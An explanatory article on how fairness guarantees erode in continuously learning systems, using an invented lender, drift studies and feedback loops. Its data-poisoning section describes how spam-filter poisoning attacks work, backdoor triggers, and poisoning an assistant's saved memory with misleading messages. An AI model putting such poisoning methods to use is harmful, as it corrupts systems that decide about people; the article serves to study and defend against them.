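# Fairness in systems that keep learning: how guarantees erode and how poisoned data can subvert them

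## Learning systems, fairness measures and poisoned data

A continuously learning system is a computer system whose behaviour changes after release because new data update it. Spam filters, fraud detectors, search engines and some credit-scoring models work this way, as do chat assistants that keep notes about their users. In contrast, a developer trains a locked model once and tests it, and the model then applies the same rule to every input. Locked models become less accurate as conditions change, and operators let systems keep learning mainly to avoid that.

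Many of these systems make or inform decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or whose payment a bank blocks. Operators therefore test them for fairness, which means roughly that the system should not treat one group worse than another without good reason. A fairness test covers one version of a system on one set of records. Once the system learns from newer records, the tested version is no longer in use, and anyone who can influence those records may be able to influence what the next version does.

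### How a released system goes on learning

Learning after release takes four forms, which differ in how often the rule changes and in who can reach the data.

Some systems use online learning, which means they update their model after each new observation. A fraud detector, for example, might adjust its weights slightly every time a bank confirms or clears a suspicious payment. Two consecutive decisions may therefore come from different models, and there is no natural pause for testing.

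Periodic retraining is slower and more common in lending. The operator collects records for some weeks or months, trains a new model on them and replaces the old one. Each retraining produces a distinct version, which someone can hold back until it passes a check.

Other systems train on user feedback such as clicks, ratings, corrections and complaints. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article on overseeing automated decisions, gives the example of a search engine that swaps its first two results because users click the second more often. Such feedback can train an online learner or one that is retrained periodically. These systems are distinctive because the public supplies the training signal, including people the operator knows nothing about.

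The last form is stored memory. An assistant built on a language model may save a note from one conversation, or fetch a document from a collection that others can edit, and add that text to the input of a later conversation. This changes the outputs without changing the model's parameters (the numbers set by training), so an operator who checks only the model file will not detect it. "Update" here therefore means any change to the model, its decision thresholds or its memory that results from new data.

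### A lender, and four measures of fairness

The examples from here on use an invented lender that scores 10,000 applicants a month, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. It periodically retrains its scoring model on the repayment records of past borrowers. The lender approves 60% of group A (5,400 people) and 57% of group B (570 people). The fairness gap, the difference between the two approval rates, is 3 percentage points, which is within the lender's own tolerance of 5.

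A gap in approval rates measures the distance from demographic parity, which requires

Pr(approved | group A) = Pr(approved | group B).

The measure is easy to compute, since the lender knows whom it approved. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully among applicants in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. They also object that if the groups repay at different rates, a lender that predicted repayment perfectly and approved only those who would repay would violate it.

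Their own proposals bring in the outcome. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups:

Pr(approved | would repay, group A) = Pr(approved | would repay, group B).

Equalized odds requires this and also equal approval rates across the two groups for people who would default, so both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The lender never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so it can check these measures only with further assumptions or data.

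Calibration within groups requires the model's scores to match actual outcome rates in each group. If the model gives each applicant in a set a 90% chance of repaying, then about 90% of the group A members in that set should repay, and so should about 90% of the group B members.

These aims sound like variants of one another, and they can conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that someone could see which of the lender's applicants would repay:

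| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 8,100 (90%) | 840 (84%) |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 5,265 (65%) | 546 (65%) |
| Approved, of those who would default | 135 (15%) | 24 (15%) |
| Approved in all | 5,400 (60%) | 570 (57%) |
| Share of approved borrowers who repay | 97.5% | 95.8% |

Equalized odds holds exactly. Demographic parity fails by 3 points, and approval is a slightly weaker sign of repayment in group B, where 4.2% of borrowers default, against 2.5% in group A. Both gaps follow from the difference in base rates, the 90% and 84% in the second row. The lender could close the approval gap by approving another 30 people in group B, but the error rates would no longer match, whichever 30 it picked.

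Two papers show that this tension is general. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of tools that predict reoffending, proves that when base rates differ between groups, a tool whose positive predictions are equally reliable in both groups must have unequal false positive or false negative rates. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores. It considers three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who turn out positive receive the same average score in both groups, and so do people who turn out negative. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. They can hold approximately only if the data come close to one of those two cases.

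So someone has to choose a measure, and that choice is partly moral and legal. The lender uses the approval gap because it can observe that gap every month. It would still have had to choose a measure if it had deleted the group field from the application form. As Hardt and colleagues note, a model can usually reconstruct group membership from other fields, and without the group field the lender could not measure the gap.

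### What a fairness guarantee fixes

A fairness guarantee specifies a model, a population, a metric, a tolerance and a level of confidence, most of which a statement such as "our model is fair" leaves out. The lender might guarantee, with 95% confidence, that version 1 of its scoring model keeps the approval gap below 5 points for applicants from the same population as those in the test.

Showing with 95% confidence that the gap is within the tolerance can take more than one month of data, because group B supplies only 1,000 applicants a month. Chance alone moves a one-month estimate of the gap by about 1.6 points in either direction (one standard error), so a measured gap of 3 points is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true gap as high as 5.7, which is over the tolerance. With two months of data at the same approval rates, that upper limit falls to 4.9. Nearly all of the uncertainty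 comes from group B, the smaller group, so more applicants from group A would hardly help.

The metric and the tolerance change only when somebody decides to change them. The other three parts can give way without any such decision.

An update replaces the model, so the result of the old test on version 1 may not hold for version 2, even if the two differ only slightly. If version 2 rejects 20 people in group B whom version 1 would have approved, and changes nothing else, group B's approval rate falls to 55% and the gap reaches 5 points. Those 20 decisions are 0.2% of the month's total, so a check on overall accuracy could easily miss them.

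Updates can also undo fairness repairs. Hardt and colleagues show how to correct an unfair score after training by setting a separate approval threshold for each group. They calculate the thresholds from the joint distribution of score, group and outcome, so the thresholds may no longer be right if an update shifts the scores.

Locking a model does not protect against a change in who applies. Suppose a local employer closes and the share of group B applicants who would repay falls from 84% to 78%, while the lender goes on approving 65% of those who would repay and 15% of those who would default. It now approves 507 group B applicants who would repay and 33 who would default, or 54% of the group, and the gap in approval rates between the groups has doubled to 6 points. Equalized odds still holds, and the gap grew without an attack or any change to the model. Researchers call a change in a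 fairness gap after release fairness drift, whether it comes from the population or from routine updates, and they have measured it in practice.

Poisoned data corrupt the evidence behind the 95% figure, which assumes that the test records are a fair sample of genuine applicants. Suppose the lender approves 54% of group B, so that the true gap is 6 points, and a dishonest broker adds 50 fabricated group B applications to the test records, all written so that the model will approve them. The records then contain 590 approvals out of 1,050, or 56.2%, and the measured gap falls to 3.8 points. More computation on those records would not restore the guarantee, because the problem is where they came from. If forged records reach the training data, the attacker can also influence the model itself.

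### What testing can and cannot settle

Testing has limits even when nobody has poisoned the data and the model doesn't change. Kroll and colleagues distinguish two ways of examining software, reading its code and running it on chosen inputs. Reading the code is of little use when a model learned its rule from data because, as they point out in a 2016 draft of the article, the source code shows the learning method but not the resulting rule. Running the software tells an examiner more, but only about the inputs tried. A loan form with twenty fields and ten possible answers to each allows 10^20 different applications, and the lender sees 10,000 a month. Kroll and colleagues argue that no finite amount of testing can make an observer certain of what the program would do with an untried input, even one that differs only slightly from an input already tested.

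This argument concerns certainty about individual cases, whereas a fairness gap is an average. A few thousand applicants are enough to estimate an average quite well, provided future applicants resemble those in the sample. But the sample leaves open how the system behaves on rare inputs. This matters for security because an attacker may plant a backdoor, which is behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase in the employer field. A sample of ordinary applicants would almost never contain that phrase. Conventional software has the same problem, and Kroll and colleagues cite a line of network security devices in which a back door remained for years despite expert review.

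Their remedy is to design the system so that the desired property provably holds for every input. This works only partly for fairness. The lender could build demographic parity into its software by approving a fixed share of each group, but it could not guarantee equal opportunity this way, because that measure depends on who will repay, which is a fact about people and the economy that cannot be proved from the code. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to the article, argues more broadly that the causes of bias often lie in social processes outside the code, so constraints that designers fix in advance cannot guarantee that a system is free of bias.

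*Accountable Algorithms* briefly discusses systems that keep learning, as a problem for disclosure. An online learner changes its rule after each decision, so a published copy of the rule is out of date as soon as it appears. To reproduce the system's behaviour, an outsider would need the code, the data, and a record of exactly how and when the system interacted with its surroundings. One can infer that a fairness test result applies to the version tested, and that extending it to a later version requires a separate argument about how far the two can differ. Kroll and colleagues do not say that the result expires whenever the rule changes, and that would be too strong as a general rule, since one new record among a million will seldom change an approval rate.

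### Data poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters some of a system's training data to change how the system behaves. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) provided one of the early demonstrations of data poisoning. It studied SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads that sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure. In the paper's scenario, an organisation retrains the filter periodically, for instance every week, on the mail it has received. The attacker sends the organisation junk mail stuffed with words that occur in ordinary correspondence, and doesn't need to break into any system or falsify any labels. The organisation correctly labels this mail as spam, so after the next retraining the filter treats every word in it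 as stronger evidence of spam than before.

The arithmetic is simple enough to follow. For each word, SpamBayes computes a raw score from four counts:

score = (H × s) / (H × s + S × h)

where S and H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and s and h are the numbers of each that contain the word. Take 5,000 messages of each kind and a word that appears in 100 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages. Its score is 0.05, a strong sign of legitimate mail. Add 101 attack messages that contain the word, all filed as spam, and the score rises to 0.51, which tells the filter almost nothing. An attack message that holds an entire English dictionary, some 98,000 words, does this to a large part of the language at once. The filter then smooths the word scores and combines them into a verdict on the whole message, and legitimate mail starts to land in the spam and unsure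 folders.

In experiments on a public collection of email, 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000 (about 1%) degraded the filter so much that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. The percentage somewhat understates the amount of poisoned data, because the attack messages were enormous. At a rate of 2%, they contained more than six times as many words as all the genuine mail together. The experiments were also run in a laboratory, not against a real organisation. Still, they showed that poisoning a small share of the records can do this much damage, at least to a learner as simple as this one.

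A second attack in the same study bears more directly on fairness. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends spam containing the rival's name, its products and its employees' names, and the retrained filter hides the bid when it arrives. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in a target message changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. Such an attacker wants the filter to keep working for other messages, since users would notice a broken filter and switch it off. By analogy, someone who wanted the lender to turn away group B would try to make the model worse for those 1,000 applicants and leave it unchanged for the other 9,000.

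Poisoning differs from evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input that the model will misjudge but doesn't change the model itself. A spammer who misspells a product name to get past a filter is using evasion, as is a loan applicant who overstates their income. Evasion affects the decision at hand, and a locked model is as vulnerable to it as any other. Poisoning requires a system that learns, and it affects people who had no part in it for as long as the data or their influence remain. A misleading message to an assistant with memory is evasion if it sways one reply, and poisoning if the assistant saves it and consults it in later conversations.

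The two can overlap in a system that trains on the cases it handles. If the lender approves the applicant with the inflated income, the false figure enters the repayment records, and the next version of the model learns from it. This counts as poisoning only if the applicant intended to change the model, but the effect on the model is the same either way.

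## Checking what ordinary updates do to fairness

Suppose the lender retrains its model on the latest repayment records. The approval rate rises from 60% to 61% in group A and falls from 57% to 55% in group B, so the fairness gap doubles from 3 points to 6, exceeding the lender's tolerance of 5. The overall approval rate rises slightly, from 59.7% (5,970 of 10,000 applicants) to 60.4% (6,040), because the 90 extra approvals in group A outweigh the 20 lost in group B. A manager who watches only the total would see this small increase and miss the wider gap.

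This is fairness drift, which happened here without any attack on the lender. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) raised the risk for medical software in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*. Drift can occur because one group's circumstances change more than another's, because training gives most of its weight to the larger group, or because a model loses what it learned earlier as it fits new records. The lender's decisions also shape its records, since only approved applicants can repay, but drift can occur without this effect.

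Comparing the gap before and after an update mixes these causes. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) isolate the update's effect by running the updated and unchanged models on the same records. If version 1 would have approved 60% of group A and 56% of group B among the newest applicants, the change in population accounts for one point of the increase in the lender's gap, and the update accounts for the other two.

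### When one group's circumstances change

*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) sorts changes in a population by what is changing. For the lender, group B's share of applicants might grow, applicants' incomes might fall, or fewer people might be able to repay. The link between features and outcomes can also change. If rents rise, an income that used to indicate a safe borrower may no longer do so. Most real shifts combine several of these changes.

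The effect of a change in repayment rates is easy to calculate. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, write a group's approval rate as

approval rate = r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR,

where r is the share of the group who would repay, TPR is the approval rate among those people, and FPR is the approval rate among those who would default. The original version of the lender's model approves 65% and 15% of them in both groups, so its approval rate is 15% plus half of r. Every point that group B's repayment rate falls therefore takes half a point off its approval rate. That is why the employer's closure, which cut repayment from 84% to 78%, cut approvals from 57% to 54%.

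Asiaee and Aryan prove that a fixed model keeps equalized odds through any such change, but can't satisfy demographic parity both before and after it unless the model is no better than chance or the two groups' repayment rates move in one particular proportion. For the lender, that proportion means that both rates move by the same number of percentage points. A lender that measures fairness by the approval gap should therefore expect the gap to drift whenever the two groups' repayment rates change by different amounts.

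The proof assumes that the model's inputs keep the same distribution among people who would repay, and likewise among people who would default. A factory closure could easily break this assumption by leaving many reliable payers with short job histories. If the model gives lower scores to applicants with short job histories, equalized odds can fail as well.

Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, found a large drift of this kind in Cook County, Illinois, where assessed home values determine property tax bills. The county reassesses a third of its territory each year and leaves the values fixed in between. It had long assessed cheap homes at a larger share of their market price than expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid a higher effective tax rate. Liu measures this disparity by the slope of the log assessment-to-price ratio against log price. A slope of zero is parity, and a negative slope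 means that cheap homes are over-assessed. In the southern suburbs, the slope moved from −0.46 in 2017 to −0.38, nearly a fifth closer to parity, before the county next revised any values there. Prices had risen faster in the cheaper neighbourhoods, so the fixed values had become a smaller share of what those homes would sell for.

The county then introduced a machine-learning model. In Chicago in 2021 it removed about half of the slope, which had been about −0.43, but in the southern suburbs in 2023 the same system had no detectable effect. Liu gives two reasons. The market in the suburbs had already corrected part of the distortion. The boom then stalled in the suburban neighbourhoods where prices had risen fastest, so values fitted to recent prices were too high there. In Chicago, prices in such neighbourhoods kept rising, and the model under-assessed them.

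The Chicago estimate is uncertain (p = 0.03 or 0.08, depending on the specification), and part of the explanation for the suburbs relies on models that Liu reconstructed. Even so, an auditor who had seen only one of these deployments would have credited or blamed the algorithm for changes caused by the housing market.

### How training neglects a group or forgets it

Retraining brings its own sources of drift. Most training procedures minimise the average error over all records. If nine in ten of the lender's records come from group A, that average is

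average error = 0.9 × (error on A) + 0.1 × (error on B).

An update that lowers the error on A by 0.01 and raises the error on B by 0.05 changes the average error by −0.009 + 0.005 = −0.004, which counts as an improvement in training. The average gets worse only if the error on B rises by more than nine times as much as the error on A falls.

*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) analyses this imbalance mathematically and shows that when the minority's part of the total error is small enough, the best model for everyone is very close to a model fitted to the majority alone. Training tends to approach the majority's solution first, and progress from there is slow. In one image-classification experiment, the minority made up about 3% of the data. The model needed 469 more passes through the data on average to get from the majority-only solution to the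 solution for everyone, although their parameters differed by only 0.6%. An operator who stops an update once the overall error levels off may therefore stop before the model has learned much about group B.

Adding records from the smaller group does not reliably fix this. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) describes experiments that varied each subgroup's share of the training data. It concludes that existing explanations are unreliable, including the idea that an under-represented group gains from a larger share.

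Updates can also erase earlier learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce error on the records supplied, without protecting its performance on records that are absent. If the lender updates its model only on last quarter's loans, and few of those went to self-employed people in group B, the model may get worse at judging such people even as its overall error on last quarter's loans falls.

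### Ten years of surgical risk predictions

The most detailed evidence on routine updates comes from medicine. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied 1,739,666 surgical cases at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained three models on cases from 2013, without race or ethnicity as inputs, to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023 and broke down the results by self-reported race and sex.

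They ran two versions of each model. One stayed as it was in 2013. For the other, a detector monitored the calibration of the predictions across all patients together, and when calibration worsened, they used a statistical test to select the mildest correction that would help. This led to two recalibrations of the mortality model, six of the readmission model and four of the pneumonia model. A recalibration corrects each predicted risk without changing the underlying model.

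The pneumonia model showed the clearest drift by race. Its accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients, and the gap between them widened over the decade. The model had been 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients in the 2013 test data, so that advantage must have become a deficit. Updating made the model more accurate for both groups but did not close the gap. The readmission model's performance also worsened overall, but its racial gaps stayed stable with or without updating.

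All three models started out more accurate for women than for men, by 9 to 12.5 points, and the gap widened in each of them without updating. Updating brought the gap back to near its original size in the readmission model, slowed its growth in the mortality model and made no detectable difference in the pneumonia model.

Whether a model became fairer could also depend on the measure. Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and stayed steady for women. This narrowed the calibration gap between them, so the model became fairer by that measure even as its accuracy gap widened. Updating then improved calibration more for men than for women, which restored the calibration gap. Davis and colleagues think the likely reason is that men account for 1,580,989 of the cases and women for 158,677, about ten to one. The lender's groups are almost as unequal in size.

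The type of update probably matters too. These corrections gave patients with the same predicted risk the same new prediction, whatever their group, so they can't remove an error that affects only one group. They can still widen or narrow a gap between groups, because the groups have different mixes of high and low scores, but which happens is largely a matter of luck.

Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter threshold than usual (p < 0.01). They could compare only Black and White patients, because other groups became too small when divided by quarter, and the estimates for women were imprecise. They measured how well the models performed, not how that performance affected care. Since the updates only recalibrated the models, the study can't show what full retraining would have done.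 It does show that maintenance aimed at the whole population can improve overall performance while leaving a fairness gap in place, and sometimes widening it.

### A deepfake detector that forgets unevenly

In *Time to Fake It*, Das, Böse and colleagues (2026) tested updates that change the model itself. They trained a detector of AI-generated faces on 11 datasets in order of release, from January 2019 to September 2023. Each dataset came from a different generator, beginning with face swaps in videos and ending with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The detector learned only from "real" and "fake" labels. After each step, the researchers measured its fairness by gender, age and skin tone, using labels the detector never saw.

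Two baselines marked the extremes. The "accumulated" detector trained on all the data released so far, and the "naive" one trained only on the newest dataset. Between them came six methods designed to reduce forgetting:

- EWC penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier data.
- DER++ and GradMatch keep a small store of old examples and rehearse them.
- S-Prompts, PINA and SOYO freeze the main network and learn a small add-on for each generator. For each new image, the system then has to pick an add-on.

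Several of these methods preserved accuracy well. The accumulated detector stayed near 99% on average across the generators seen so far, while the naive detector dropped to 46.6% by the fifth dataset and recovered only modestly. SOYO finished at about 93%, and DER++ and GradMatch at about 88%.

Fairness held up less well. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best-served and worst-served groups on images from the first generator.

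| | Gender | Age | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first dataset | 0.2 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| After all 11: accumulated | 0.1 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Naive | 11.9 | 10.4 | 41.4 |
| EWC | 8.6 | 10.9 | 45.7 |
| DER++ | 2.9 | 21.5 | 28.8 |
| GradMatch | 3.3 | 22.1 | 23.1 |
| S-Prompts | 1.9 | 16.6 | 28.6 |
| PINA | 1.7 | 11.0 | 53.1 |
| SOYO | 1.2 | 13.7 | 54.7 |

SOYO, the most accurate of the six methods, ended with the largest gap by skin tone, and all six had a larger gap by age than the naive detector. These comparisons may make the six methods look less fair than they are. A detector that performs badly for everyone can have small gaps, which makes the naive detector look better by comparison. And with ten skin tones, some of them rare in the data, one poorly served group is enough to produce a large difference between the best and worst results. But the other measures mostly worsened too.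 For DER++, the gap in the rate of "fake" verdicts narrowed on some datasets while the accuracy gap grew, so checking only demographic parity would have suggested that fairness had improved.

Fairness losses did not track accuracy losses either. DER++ lost only about 6 points of accuracy on the third dataset, but its accuracy gap between age groups grew more there than on any other dataset.

Das and colleagues then asked whether the methods forget the groups with the least data, and found that this was partly true. The stores of old examples had roughly the same mix of groups as the data, so they held few examples from rare groups for the model to rehearse. But SOYO picked the right add-on for fewer than half of the images of people with the darkest skin tones, and for 50–60% of those with the lightest, although the darkest tones had more training data. EWC protected what the model had learned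 about dark-skinned women, who made up about 12% of the data, better than what it had learned about women with medium skin tones, who made up about 34%. An operator therefore can't tell from group sizes alone which groups the model will serve worse after an update.

Earlier studies reported that methods of this kind improve fairness. Das and colleagues reply that those studies relied on a single measure or showed the model one demographic group at a time, which rarely happens in practice.

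A new deepfake generator is a much more abrupt change than a new month of loan applicants, so the lender should expect smaller effects. The study's accumulated baseline is encouraging, because a detector retrained on all the data so far stayed about as fair as it began. The lender could do the same by keeping its old records. However, repayment records from before the factory closed may be a poor guide to today's borrowers, whereas old deepfake images are still correctly labelled.

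### How far a fairness gap can move

Theory can put a ceiling on drift if the operator can put a ceiling on the change in the population. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derive such bounds for a model that stays fixed. When only repayment rates change, the gap in approval rates between two groups obeys

increase in gap ≤ m(A) × |TPR(A) − FPR(A)| + m(B) × |TPR(B) − FPR(B)|,

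where m is the most that each group's repayment rate could move. For the lender's original model, both differences are 65% − 15%, or 0.5. If neither repayment rate moves by more than 2 points, the gap can grow by at most 1 + 1 = 2 points, from 3 to 5, and stays within the tolerance.

The bound is exact in some cases and loose in others. When the factory closed, only group B's repayment rate moved, by 6 points. The bound allowed the gap to grow by 3 points, and it grew by exactly 3. If both groups' rates had fallen by 6 points, the bound would have allowed an increase of 6, but the gap would not have moved. As Chen and colleagues note, the bound ignores the direction of each change. It also implies a trade-off, since the better a model separates good borrowers from bad, the further its approval gap can move.

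A second bound covers changes in applicants' features, when people with the same features remain equally likely to repay:

increase in gap ≤ √(p(A) × (1 − p(A)) × V(A)) + √(p(B) × (1 − p(B)) × V(B)).

Here p is a group's approval rate, and V measures how much the group's mix of applicants has changed. V is the variance of the ratio of each kind of applicant's current share of the group to its previous share. If, in each group, the kinds of applicant who made up half the total become 10% more common and the rest become 10% less common, V is 0.01 and the bound allows the gap to grow by almost 10 points. That is of little use to a lender with a tolerance of 5 points. The bound is widest for approval rates near 50%, and the lender's are fairly close to that.

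To use either bound, an operator must know in advance which kind of change to expect and how large it could be in each group. Both are hard to establish, and the lender's error rates also depend on the outcomes of applicants it turned down. Asiaee and Aryan partly address this. If the error rates are known and have not changed, the lender can estimate the repayment rate from new applications before any loan falls due. For example, a group B approval rate of 54% implies that (54 − 15) / 0.5 = 78% of applicants would repay. But this estimate is wrong if some other kind of change caused the fall in approvals.

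*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) computes the worst fairness gap over every population within a set distance of the observed data, without specifying a particular pattern of change. Distance here means roughly how much people's features would have to change to turn one population into the other. The operator still has to choose the distance. The method also holds each group's size and outcome rate fixed, so its guarantee would not cover the factory closure.

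All these bounds apply to a fixed model and a changing population. Retraining produces a model with new error rates and a new starting gap, so the lender has to measure both again.

Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2024) found in *Is it Still Fair?* that it can be misleading to track how much the applicants have changed and worry only when the change is large. They tested ordinary models and models built to be fair on five datasets, measuring drift in the input features on a scale from 0 to 1. In records from an Australian university course, the difference in drift between two groups of students rose from 0.15 in one period to 0.20 in the next, while the gap in equalized odds fell from 0.07 to 0.05. The direction of the bias was no more predictable, because the same group drifted more in both periods, yet by one measure of error rates the model was biased against that group in the first and in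 its favour in the second.

This doesn't contradict the bounds, since a large shift allows a large change in fairness but doesn't necessarily cause one. The evidence is limited because each dataset had only two later periods to compare, and the researchers created the drift in two of the five datasets. Deho and colleagues also found that drift was more informative when it affected the features that mattered most to the model and differed sharply between groups. This happened in the university data, where one fairness gap reached 0.28. In a bank fraud dataset, the most important features barely drifted and the models stayed close to fair.

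No model built to be fair kept both its fairness and its accuracy across all the datasets and measures. In another of the university's courses, the model with the widest demographic parity gap in the first two periods had the narrowest in the third.

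## Checking whether decisions distort the next training data

The lender retrains its model on the repayment records of past borrowers, and its decisions determine who becomes a borrower. This feedback loop can preserve or widen a fairness gap even when nothing outside the system changes.

### Refused applicants leave no repayment record

Retraining tends to correct overestimates of a group's chance of repaying but preserve underestimates. Suppose version 1 of the model learned from records that included only a few self-employed people in group B, several of whom happened to default. It estimates such applicants' chance of repaying at 50%, when it is really 85%, so the lender refuses them all. The next batch of records contains nothing about them, so there is no new data to raise version 2's estimate. If version 1 had overestimated their chance of repaying, the lender would have approved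 them, seen more defaults than it expected, and had the data to correct the estimate.

Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that appear only after certain decisions. In the earlier illustration, the lender refuses 430 applicants from group B each month, and 294 of them (68%) would have repaid. Its repayment records cover only the 570 it approved, of whom 95.8% repay. If a new version approved half as many people from group B (273 who would repay and 12 who would default), the repayment rate would still be 95.8%. The records would not show that the lender had refused another 273 applicants who would have repaid.

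Bauer, Pfeuffer and colleagues observed this effect experimentally in *The Terminator of Social Welfare?*. They used a two-player game in which one player decides whether to hand over 10 units of money, which double when transferred, and the other decides whether to return the favour. The second players said in advance what they would do in either case, so the researchers knew what would have followed each refusal. They then let AI systems with varying degrees of bias against women decide for the first player. All the systems performed equally well when judged only by the outcomes a real operator would see, but the strongly biased ones caused considerable losses. The game is much simpler than lending, but a lender's data would not have allowed this comparison because they don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

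Recent work tries to estimate the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows mathematically that naive solutions do not guarantee fairness. It proposes predicting the unseen outcomes with a second model and accounting for that model's errors when estimating the true fairness gap. In partly simulated environments, this method did about as well as a system that knew every outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) also treats training only on accepted cases as the naive approach, and it uses the features of rejected applicants, which the lender has on file.

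### Patrols find crime where police send them

Police records have the same weakness, because officers discover crime only where they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded incident in area A, and each black ball for one in area B. Every day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and an officer patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

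Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate, but the records start with six incidents in A and four in B. The first few days might go like this:

| Patrol | Crime discovered | Records in A | Records in B | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| A | Yes | 7 | 4 | 64% |
| A | No | 7 | 4 | 64% |
| A | Yes | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| B | Yes | 8 | 5 | 62% |

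Each new record shifts the proportions less than the one before, so the split of patrols eventually settles, at a level that depends on chance. The long-run share of patrols in A follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting counts, here 6 and 4. It averages 60% and typically falls between about 45% and 75%. The correct share is 50%, which collecting more data in this way will not reveal, but sending patrols to a random area each day would.

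The result is more extreme if crime rates differ. The chance that the next recorded incident comes from B is

(b × q(B)) / (a × q(A) + b × q(B)),

where a and b are the numbers of records so far in A and B, and q is the chance that a patrol in that area discovers a crime. Let q be 10% in A and 11% in B, so that B should receive 52.4% of patrols. When B has half of the records, it supplies 52.4% of the new ones. But once B has 52.4% of the records, it supplies 54.8% of the new ones, and at 54.8% it supplies 57.1%. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all patrols go to B.

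When crime rates are this close, the long-run outcome takes a very long time to appear. If the two areas start with equal numbers of records, A's records have to grow about a thousandfold before B has twice as many. Larger differences in crime rates speed this up, and so does discarding old records. In a simulation with drug-crime figures from Oakland, California, one neighbourhood started with 609 recorded incidents and another with 379, and old records gradually dropped out. The first neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days. Adding incidents reported by residents, which do not depend on patrols, reduced the error but did not remove it.

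The proposed correction is to discard discovered incidents in proportion to how often police visit the area. Suppose police spend 900 days in A and 100 in B, and discover a crime on 10% of days in each. They record 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves nine in each area, which matches the equal crime rates. Keeping every record but giving less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas has the same effect. With the correction, the simulated patrols moved to roughly the right shares. The predictions of PredPol, a commercial program used by police in Los Angeles, did too, though they remained noisy.

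The correction assumes that patrols discover crime at its true rate. If officers pursue an offence in one area and overlook it in another, reweighting leaves that bias in place. A column published by the American Mathematical Society similarly argues that such adjustments cannot fix predictions based on flawed crime reports. The correction also requires every area to have some chance of a visit. A lender with a fixed cutoff never approves applicants who miss it, so it has no repayment records from them to reweight.

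### When retraining corrects a bias

Feedback can also reduce discrimination. In *Feedback Loops in Machine Learning*, Bauer, Heigl and colleagues (2024) simulated a setting like loan approval, where a model's predictions affected which outcomes it could learn from next, and found that continuous updating can reduce discrimination over time. Biased systems in the game experiment also improved as they gathered more representative data in a stable setting without other discrimination. This was probably because they still accepted some women, whose behaviour then corrected the model. The lender accepted no self-employed applicants, so their behaviour could not correct its model.

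People who could override the predictions sometimes blocked the correction, and could even make an initially unbiased model discriminatory. If loan officers reject group B applicants whom the model would approve, the model cannot learn from the repayments those applicants would have made. Yet *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* reports that clinicians who were sceptical of a model's predictions greatly weakened a feedback loop. Both findings can hold if the effect of overrides depends on the reasons for them. Independent judgement adds information that the model did not produce, whereas prejudice adds a new distortion.

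In *Algorithmic Discrimination*, SAFE, the Frankfurt finance institute that supported the game experiment, recommends pairing continued learning with safeguards against human discrimination. The lender could start by logging every override and comparing the override rates for groups A and B. In the healthcare study, models updated online were more vulnerable to the loop than models refitted on all the data.

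### Training on an earlier model's outputs

If an operator fills in missing outcomes with the model's own predictions, the next model will learn from the old model's mistakes as if they were real outcomes. For example, if the lender recorded all 430 refused applicants in group B as defaulters, its data would show 54.6% of the group repaying, when the true figure is 84%.

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) tested chains of image classifiers in which each model learned from labels supplied by the previous one. Two of their datasets contained digits in two colours, with the colours standing in for demographic groups. Over 40 generations, accuracy on these datasets fell by 10–15%. On the harder of the two, the gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds each grew by about 0.2, out of a maximum of 1. On FairFace, a set of face photographs, accuracy at predicting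 gender fell from 57% to chance level within 10 generations, and the equalized odds gap again grew by 0.2.

In other chains, the images also came from a sequence of generators, each trained on the previous one's output. With celebrity photographs, the gender group that the study treats as minoritised eventually disappeared from the generated images.

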